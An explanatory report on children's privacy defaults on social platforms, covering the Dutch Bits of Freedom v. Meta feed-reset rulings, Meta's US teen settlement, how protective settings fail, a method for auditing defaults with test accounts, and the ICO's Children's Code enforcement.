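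On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta over repeated resets of users' choice of a non-profiled feed. It reasoned that users choose that feed deliberately, and that opening another part of the app is not a decision to undo the choice. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that having to choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. The court found breaches of Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) and of Article 27(3), which requires platforms to make the choice between recommenders directly and easily accessible. It also considered the resets contrary to the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

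The court gave Meta two weeks to do two things for users in the Netherlands:

- keep a user's choice of feed when they move between sections or close and reopen the app or website;
- make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, in Instagram's Reels section, and on Facebook's home page and Reels section.

The penalty was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta replied that the work would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the Dutch elections on 29 October. The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the order. Meta therefore needed less time than it had estimated, but more than the two weeks it was given.

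Resetting the feed choice each time the app opens makes a large difference even among people who look for the option. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users choose the non-profiled feed and each opens the app ten times a day. If the setting lasts, all 500 of their daily visits use that feed. If it resets and they choose the feed again on 40% of visits, only 200 do, though the company could still report that 50 users had chosen it.

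The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. By then, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA and said it would contest that finding in separate full proceedings. The appeal was mostly about whether the case was urgent.

Bits of Freedom lost on two other points. It argued that the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram's iPhone app did not make clear that another feed was available. The judges accepted Meta's explanation that people commonly recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. It also complained that the non-profiled version lacked important functions, but the judges did not examine this because the group had not attached a claim to it.

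Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how the lower courts applied the law and does not reconsider the facts. Fabbri expects that a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts across the EU read these articles, while a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the same feed design as the rest of the EU. Meta argues that the European Commission and other regulators should decide the matter, not national courts.

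The order makes a choice last but does not change the default.

### Meta's 90-day prompts

The Meta judgment in the United States also leaves the personalised feed on, but teenagers don't have to find the alternative themselves. Meta must clearly offer the Non-Personalized Feed within ten days of identifying a new teen account, and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. PPC Land reports that Meta may not preselect or favour either option and must present the choice separately from other settings.

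These rules prevent some common tricks. For example, Meta can't put the offer in the middle of a long form about notifications or make "Stay on For You" the only bright button. But teenagers see the question while already using the personalised feed, so those who close the screen without reading it stay on that feed.

Repeating the offer might increase the number of teenagers who accept it. Suppose 4% of those still on the personalised feed accept each time. A 13-year-old with a new account sees the offer four times in the first year and about 21 times by the age of 18.

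Share who have switched = 1 − 0.96ⁿ, where n is the number of prompts

On this calculation, 15% of new users would have given up the personalised feed after four prompts and 58% after 21. The real figures would probably be lower, because people who have refused several times are less likely to accept the next offer, and some will turn the reminders off. Even without allowing for this, 85% would still have the personalised feed at the end of their first year.

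The judgment also requires that users be able to reach optional protections, such as turning off autoplay, within three gestures and see them without scrolling, under a clear label and in an intuitive place. An auditor can check most of these requirements by counting taps, which is easier than deciding whether a "v" is obvious.

Instagram began introducing the feed in December 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that teenagers can apply it to the home feed, Reels or both. Those who do can still open the algorithmic feed, so Instagram should return them to their chosen feed on the next visit. Otherwise, it will recreate the problem that the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to fix.

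### How protection fails

A company that earns more from profiled users has a reason to offer a protective setting that few people use. The Center for Digital Democracy, a US advocacy group, argues that the settlement addresses some effects of Meta's business model without changing the model. At the Oakland trial, jurors saw an internal document stating that the company sometimes complies with regulation "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Questioned by the states' lawyer, Fogu did not remember whether he had written the passage. Meta (2026) points to decisions that could have reduced engagement, such as making all teen accounts private by default.

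A setting can comply on paper and still fail in three common ways.

| Failure | What the teenager meets | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | The app asks again after each refusal | Most people who turn profiling on do so straight after a prompt, often after several refusals, and many soon turn it off |
| Buried control | The switch is deep in the menus or has a vague label | Many people open the settings and leave without changing anything, and use jumps when the switch moves somewhere easier to find |
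| Degraded alternative | The protective version loses useful functions | People choose it and switch back within days, often just after looking for the missing function |

**Nagging.** The formula for Meta's prompts also applies to prompts that ask users to give up privacy. Suppose profiling is off by default and the app asks every month whether to turn it on. If 4% of the remaining users agree each time, 39% will have it on after a year, or 88% if the app asks weekly. The company could truthfully say that profiling was off by default and that every user who has it on agreed to it. A reasonable limit would be to ask once, and then again only if the child opens the setting.

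The Dutch order created a chance to measure how much the position of a control matters. Meta gave most users in the Netherlands the new design on 6 January 2026, but bugs and other technical problems kept about 4% on the old one until mid-March. Meta could estimate the effect of the new design, including the end of the resets, by comparing the share of each group that chose the non-profiled feed. The estimate would be rough because the 4% may not have been typical users.

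**Degraded alternatives.** Bits of Freedom complained that people who chose Instagram's non-profiled timeline lost direct access to messages, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*. Showing people their messages doesn't require a profile of their interests, so Meta didn't need to remove the shortcut to protect privacy. If people then return to the profiled feed, Meta may conclude that they prefer personalisation when they only wanted their messages. For a fair comparison, the two versions must differ only in how the software chooses posts.

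### Young people's choices

Critics can argue that protective defaults override what young people want. A teenager who enjoys recommended videos has to take an extra step to get them, which implies that they have made a bad choice. Mosseri's remark that most teens didn't want Take a Break is a version of this argument.

However, inaction is weak evidence of what someone wants, as Apple's prompt showed. If leaving Take a Break off proved that teenagers didn't want it, leaving profiling off would prove the same about profiling. A company can't treat inaction as a choice only when the result suits it. Whatever the default is, some teenagers will have to change it to get what they want. Those who want recommendations will notice that they are missing more easily than those who dislike profiling will notice that it is happening.

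The objection is much stronger when even a 17-year-old can't change the setting alone, as under California's SB 976. Under the Meta judgment, a supervising parent can choose the Non-Personalized Feed, and the teenager then needs the parent's approval to switch back. The UK approach respects older teenagers' choices better, provided the service has safeguards for those who turn profiling on.

A service would do better to start every new user on the non-profiled feed, as the Children's Code requires, and ask one neutral question about which feed they want after two weeks, when they know the first feed and can try the alternative for a day. Requiring a choice at sign-up, with neither option preselected, would avoid relying on inaction, but a 13-year-old signing up has seen neither feed and mainly wants to get past the screen.

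### The work left to parents

Parental controls let parents make the decision but also give them more work. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *You only get like two hours of alcohol*, report that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thought the Meta settlement focused too much on tools for parents and too little on restricting harmful features. He was also disappointed that the settlement does not turn recommendation algorithms off by default.

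Meta argues that parents know their own teenagers best and should be in charge. In a 2025 Ipsos survey that Meta commissioned, 94% of US parents said Teen Accounts were helpful. This is evidence that parents like protections that are already on, but not that they would find and set up optional ones. The European Commission's criticism of these controls implies that teenagers whose parents are overworked, absent or uneasy with technology would be the least likely to benefit.

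Invented figures illustrate how much Golin's objection to the default matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers have a parent who uses the supervision tools, and 30 of those parents choose the non-personalised feed. If 5% of the other 970 teenagers choose it themselves, about 79 of the 1,000 end up with it. If the feed were the default and 5% switched away, 950 would have it without any parent having to act.

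Meta's repeated prompts should achieve higher take-up than the 5% in this example and the 1.8% who used Take a Break when it was optional. But more than half of all teenagers would have to choose the option to match even a weak default that 45% of users abandoned. EPIC still calls the settlement's commitments an improvement, which is fair because American teenagers on Instagram previously could not make a feed without recommendations their default. Take-up figures from the first few rounds of prompts will show how far the option falls short of a protective default.

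## Checking that the defaults work

A setting can show "off" while the recommender still uses the data that turning it off should block. The company's staff, a regulator or an outside researcher can catch many of these faults with a few phones and some test accounts. Others show up only in the company's internal records. An audit should start with what any user can see and finish with a statistical test of the feed.

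### Creating the accounts

The tester opens new accounts at several declared ages in each country or state whose rules apply. Useful ages for the UK are 12, 13, 15, 16, 17 and 18. If the app's minimum age is 13, it should refuse the 12-year-old. The tester then tries again on the same phone with an earlier birth year, to check whether a refused child could get in by entering a false one. Children told ICO researchers that many platforms never asked for a birth date, or offered only ages above the minimum.

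Tests should include an account registered to a 17-year-old, because some services stop protecting users too early. Until the ICO intervened, the messaging app Viber turned personalised advertising off by default for users up to 16 but not for 17-year-olds. A tester using only an account registered to a 15-year-old would have missed the problem.

Each test account needs its own phone, phone number and internet connection, or the service may link the accounts and treat them as one person. A facial age check will probably classify an adult tester as an adult. Test accounts therefore show how a service treats the teenagers it recognises, but finding out how many it misses requires the age check's error rates.

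Testing new accounts also doesn't show what settings existing users have. When X stopped letting under-18s opt in to location sharing, about 1,209 users who had already opted in kept the feature, according to the ICO. The video service Vimeo applied its private default only to accounts created after November 2024. A company can check older accounts in its own database, but an outsider needs volunteers who have them.

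### Recording the settings

For each account, the tester lists every setting that affects personal data and notes:

- its state before the user changes anything;
- who can change it, how many taps that takes and what the screen says;
- its state after the user closes the app, installs an update or logs in on another phone.

The tester repeats this on iPhone, Android and the web, since the versions can differ, and keeps dated screen recordings in case the company later changes the design.

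The tester next checks what others can see, because a teenager who has switched off profiling can still appear in other people's recommendations. The tester posts a harmless video from each teenage account, then looks for it from an adult's account and from a browser that isn't logged in.

### The finding on TikTok's teenage accounts

In preliminary findings on 24 July 2026, the European Commission objected to strangers being able to see teenagers' videos on TikTok. Teenagers can set their accounts to public, which may let anyone view their videos, even without a TikTok account. The For You feed can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) asks TikTok to make content on these public accounts visible by default only to users the teenager has accepted. Older teenagers could still choose a wider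 audience within TikTok, but not outside it. The Commission also wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos in the For You feed.

TikTok replied that under-18s' accounts are private by default and that teenage accounts have more than 50 preset privacy and safety features, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU preliminary findings under Digital Services Act find TikTok in breach*. This doesn't contradict the Commission, which objects to what happens after a teenager leaves the default. A tester who recorded only the default settings would therefore have passed TikTok. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Fortune (2026) that 13- to 15-year-olds can "easily" make a private account public, and that default settings are "not a beauty contest" and must be effective.

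Under the Commission's demand, a 17-year-old musician who wants an audience would lose TikTok's main way of finding one and have to rely on search, followers and links. The Commission asks for minors of every age to be removed from recommendations, but the case for this is much stronger at 13 than at 17.

### Capturing the data the app sends

To see what an app collects, the tester routes the phone's traffic through a computer that records it. Apps encrypt their traffic, so the tester installs a certificate on the phone that lets the computer decrypt it. Some apps don't work with this certificate, and for those the tester can see only which servers the phone contacted and how much data it sent.

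The most useful comparison is between two identical visits, one with profiling on and one with it off. If both recordings contain a message showing that the account watched a certain video for 14 seconds, the switch has not stopped collection. This does not prove a breach, because the app may need the playback position to resume the video, but the company has to explain what else it does with the figure.

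Location needs a separate check. The tester refuses the location permission, uploads a photo with coordinates in the file, and searches the outgoing data for those coordinates. If the service lets users download their data, the tester should also request a copy for each account. If an account has always had profiling off but its copy lists guessed interests, that is a strong sign that the setting has failed.

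### Testing whether the feed still responds to behaviour

An app could pass all these checks and still use viewing history, because the ranking happens on the company's servers. The tester can look for the effect of viewing history in the feed itself. The figures in the following example are invented.

The tester opens eight accounts for 15-year-olds in London, with profiling off and no followed accounts, and randomly assigns four to a lingering group (L1 to L4) and four to a comparison group (C1 to C4). For three days, at the same hours, every account scrolls through 200 videos. The lingering accounts watch any video about diets to the end and skip everything else after three seconds. The comparison accounts skip every video after three seconds. On the fourth morning, the tester opens the app on all eight accounts at the same moment and records the first 50 videos in each feed.

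Waiting overnight between visits helps to distinguish a stored profile from a session feed, which reacts only to the current visit. Opening the app at the same time for each feed prevents changes in what is popular from making the feeds look different.

The overlap between two feeds is the number of videos that appear in both, from 0 to 50. Eight accounts make 28 pairs:

| | L2 | L3 | L4 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
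|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 33 | 29 | 31 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| **L2** | | 30 | 34 | 22 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| **L3** | | | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| **L4** | | | | 23 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| **C1** | | | | | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| **C2** | | | | | | 39 | 35 |
| **C3** | | | | | | | 37 |

Even accounts that behave identically don't get identical feeds, since the app fills some places at random. The 12 pairs within a group share 34 videos on average, and the 16 pairs from different groups share 24.75:

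difference = 34 − 24.75 = 9.25

The tester then uses a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels, to judge whether chance could produce a gap of 9.25. If profiling is really off, lingering made no difference, so any other division of the eight accounts into two groups of four would be equally valid. There are 35 ways to divide them, and the tester recalculates the gap for each one. Swapping L3 with C1, for example, reduces it to about 2.0.

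The real division gives the largest difference of all 35, because every pair within a group shares at least 29 videos and no pair from different groups shares more than 28. If lingering had no effect, the real division would have a 1 in 35 chance, or 2.9%, of giving the largest difference. Researchers usually treat a probability below 5% as evidence of a real effect, so the tester has good reason to think that viewing behaviour is influencing the feed.

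The tester should also count the diet videos in each feed. If the accounts that lingered get 12 on average and the comparison accounts get 4, the first group's feeds have moved towards what those accounts watched, which is what a leaking profile would cause.

Six accounts can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 10%, however badly the profile leaks. With two groups of ten, there are 92,378 possible splits, which allows a much smaller p-value, and a computer can check a random sample of them.

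A result above 5% doesn't prove that the setting works. Three days may be too short to affect the feed, or the service may have recognised the accounts as automated and given them all a generic feed. The tester should therefore repeat the procedure with profiling on. If the groups still look alike, the test can't detect personalisation, so the result with profiling off is little evidence that the setting works.

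Tests can also raise false alarms. Someone who tests 20 combinations of age and app section at the 5% threshold should expect one alarm on average even if every setting works. Repeating a test that raised an alarm, this time with new accounts, is an easy way to check the result before accusing a company.

### What outside testers cannot see

| Question | Why an outsider can't tell | Internal record that would help |
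|---|---|---|
| Does the company keep watch time after the switch is off? | The phone may send the playback position either way | Stored data for the test accounts, and deletion logs |
| Does it train the shared model on that data? | One person's data has no visible effect on the feed | The data sources and filters for each training run |
| Do other systems, such as advertising, read it? | The reading takes place on the company's servers | Logs of which systems opened the data |
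| How many teenagers have the protective settings? | Test accounts show the design, not how many people have it | Counts of accounts by age and setting |
| Do some teenagers get different settings in an experiment? | The test accounts may not be part of it | A register of experiments, with the ages included |

Auditors can use test accounts to check a company's internal records. An auditor can run the accounts for a month, then give the company their names and ask for everything it holds about them. Because the auditor already knows what each account watched and what its phone sent, the auditor can spot missing entries. If the company learns the names only at the end, it can't tidy the records in advance.

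Testing from outside can also make a service look worse than it is. In *Children's code strategy* (2025), an interim review of its work, the ICO acknowledges that 13 platforms turned out to have some good practice already. It had earlier rated ten of them amber or red on the same subject.

### The ICO's review of 34 platforms

The ICO began its strategy for enforcing the Children's Code in April 2024 with a review of 34 social media and video-sharing platforms. It chose them using app download figures, Ofcom's research on what children use, and whether the terms of service allowed under-18s. Staff posing as children of different ages signed up and noted the main settings and privacy information. They did not interact with other users.

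The method covers the first two steps of the audit, creating accounts and recording settings. It worked well for visible defaults. Most platforms had precise location sharing off by default, though some appeared to nudge children to turn it on. Some showed children no advertising. The ICO found that platforms used a wide range of children's data in their recommender systems and disclosed little about how they used it.

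The ICO then contacted platforms directly and published a table that named each one and described its practices. Its staff thought that the plan to publish led to quicker conversations, including with companies that had ignored earlier letters. By the end of May 2025, the results were:

| Subject | Platforms the ICO engaged | Made changes | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 | 0 |
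| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Private profiles | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Location | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Age assurance | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The ICO concluded that letters work well for simple, visible matters such as default settings, while complex ones such as recommenders need stronger powers. It had offered two platforms a voluntary audit of their recommenders, and both refused, preferring to explain their systems in conversation.

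Some platforms resolved the ICO's concerns by excluding children. BeFriend and Flickr changed their terms to admit only adults, and the video app Frog left the UK. A change in the terms doesn't show that children have left, particularly on a service that only asks users for their age.

### How the ICO counted the children affected

In the interim review, the ICO's economists estimated that changes on eight platforms had affected at least 747,000 UK children aged 3 to 17, or 6% of that age group. To get this number, they combined an Ofcom survey of which apps children use with official population estimates.

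The review also gives a figure of up to 3 million child users, with about 2 million on platforms that had already changed something and another million on platforms that planned to. This total counts a child once for each platform they use. If 500,000 children use one app and 400,000 use another, the total is 900,000 child users, but the number of individual children could be anywhere from 500,000 to 900,000. The 747,000 figure is a minimum that avoids this double counting.

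By December 2025, the ICO put the number of child users affected at over 3 million, not counting planned changes. Its August 2026 update raised the figure to nearly 5 million, according to MLex, and reported the changes to Snapchat's and Instagram's location features. The ICO was also considering further action on age assurance against six high-risk services.

A child counts as "affected" if they use a platform that changed anything, however small. Dailymotion, a French video service, added a pop-up that appears before children upload a video and reminds them not to disclose personal information. The company told the ICO that the change was worth far more than it cost, but it hadn't tracked how many users saw the message. X had received no feedback from users about its changes.

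The ICO's influence is also uncertain. Staff who worked on the strategy were relatively confident that it had contributed to most of the changes, but they were judging their own work. The ICO interviewed only three platforms. Dailymotion said that without the regulator it would have acted more slowly and made different changes. X said it would have changed its advertising anyway to match its global policy, but couldn't say whether it would have changed location sharing.

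### Mobile games and the future of the strategy

In December 2025 the ICO moved on to ten popular mobile games, announcing its review in *Children's online privacy in mobile games under spotlight* (2025). According to Naleemudeen's *The ICO Rates The Top Ten Most Popular Mobile Games* (2026), the review covers default privacy settings, location and targeted advertising. It does not cover recommendations, so the ICO might not check whether a game uses a child's play history to suggest purchases, unless it treats those suggestions as advertising. The ICO said it might later look at other parts of the Code. By August 2026 game companies had made early commitments to the ICO to tighten their privacy protections.

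The ICO also extended the whole strategy by six months and plans to publish findings on its impact this winter (Howse, 2026, *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children*). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*) and will have to finish the work.

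### The inquiries into TikTok's and Instagram's recommenders

The ICO has made the slowest progress on recommenders, where most of the evidence is held only by the company. In December 2025, TikTok's appeal was still delaying the ICO's request for information. TikTok lost the argument behind that appeal in August 2026, in the separate case over its £12.7 million fine, because its own processing was not for journalism, academic work, art or literature, according to *TikTok ruling on child-privacy fine sets precedent for online platforms* (Howse, 2026). TikTok's wider challenge to the fine continues.

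The ICO does not appear to have published findings about TikTok's recommender or about Instagram's, on which it has also questioned Meta.

Ofcom has had little more success with voluntary changes. According to Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children*, TikTok and YouTube committed to no significant changes and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. Meta agreed to bring Facebook's feeds up to Instagram's existing level of protection. Outsiders can at least test, without waiting for the courts, whether a feed responds to how long a user lingers on a post when profiling is off. If it does, a regulator would have a specific question to put to the company.

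### The independent auditor for Meta

The consent judgment between Meta and the US states gives an independent auditor the kind of internal access the ICO has lacked. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on the auditor. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the auditor can question staff, examine systems and read raw data and internal documents. This access excludes legally privileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

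The auditor can take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it. Other recommendations are not binding, but the courts can still enforce the judgment.

The audits last five years, according to Fortune (2026), so a child who is eight now would reach Instagram's minimum age around when the audits end.

Public access is more limited. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents couldn't judge the data for themselves. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting users' data and keeping safety filters hard to evade, but neither of these applies to overall figures such as the number of teenagers on each type of feed.

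The auditor's main task is to check that Meta does what the judgment requires. The judgment defines the Non-Personalized Feed by the posts it contains, so an auditor could find the feed compliant while Meta still records how long each teenager watches. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants obligations based on results, with someone independent measuring the harm young people experience. EPIC also notes that many of the terms overlap with features Meta already claims to offer. It says those features have fallen short, which an audit would miss if it only checked that they exist.

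### Changed settings and less harm

Most of the published figures count changes, but a change doesn't necessarily make children safer. A new default reduces harm only if children keep the setting, the software applies it, and the feed or the child's visibility changes enough to matter.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ICO: 11 platforms made positive changes by December 2025 | Companies that changed their practices | How much each change protects |
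| ICO: close to 5 million child users by August 2026 | Users of platforms that changed something, probably counted once per platform | Whether those children noticed or benefited |
| 5Rights Foundation: 108 changes, 2024 to 2026 | Changes to safety and privacy measures | Whether the changes work |
| Ofcom: share of UK children who encounter harmful content | Children's exposure | What caused any change |

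The 108 changes come from 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), which covers 70 platforms in the UK and EU. Only five platforms answered requests for information, so the researchers relied heavily on press releases, blogs and policy updates. These sources show what companies say they changed, but companies have little reason to announce that they have weakened a protection.

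Ofcom's figure is the closest to a measure of harm. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that the share of children encountering harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties, which began in July 2025. The duties concern harmful content, not default privacy settings, so this is only indirect evidence about the Children's Code. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmful videos each child saw, so it would not change if a feed cut a teenager's diet videos from 40 a day to two.

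A real improvement can also be too small for a survey to detect. Suppose the share of children who encounter harmful content falls from 20% to 18%. Two surveys of 1,000 children, one before and one after, would show a statistically significant fall only about one time in five. Each survey would need about 6,000 children to show it four times in five.

The ICO acknowledges in its interim review that it has no evidence yet of how children experience the changes. It planned to start research with children and parents in late 2025, too late to provide a "before" measurement for the changes it had counted by May. The research could still provide one for recommenders, since none of the seven platforms the ICO had engaged with about recommenders had changed anything by then.
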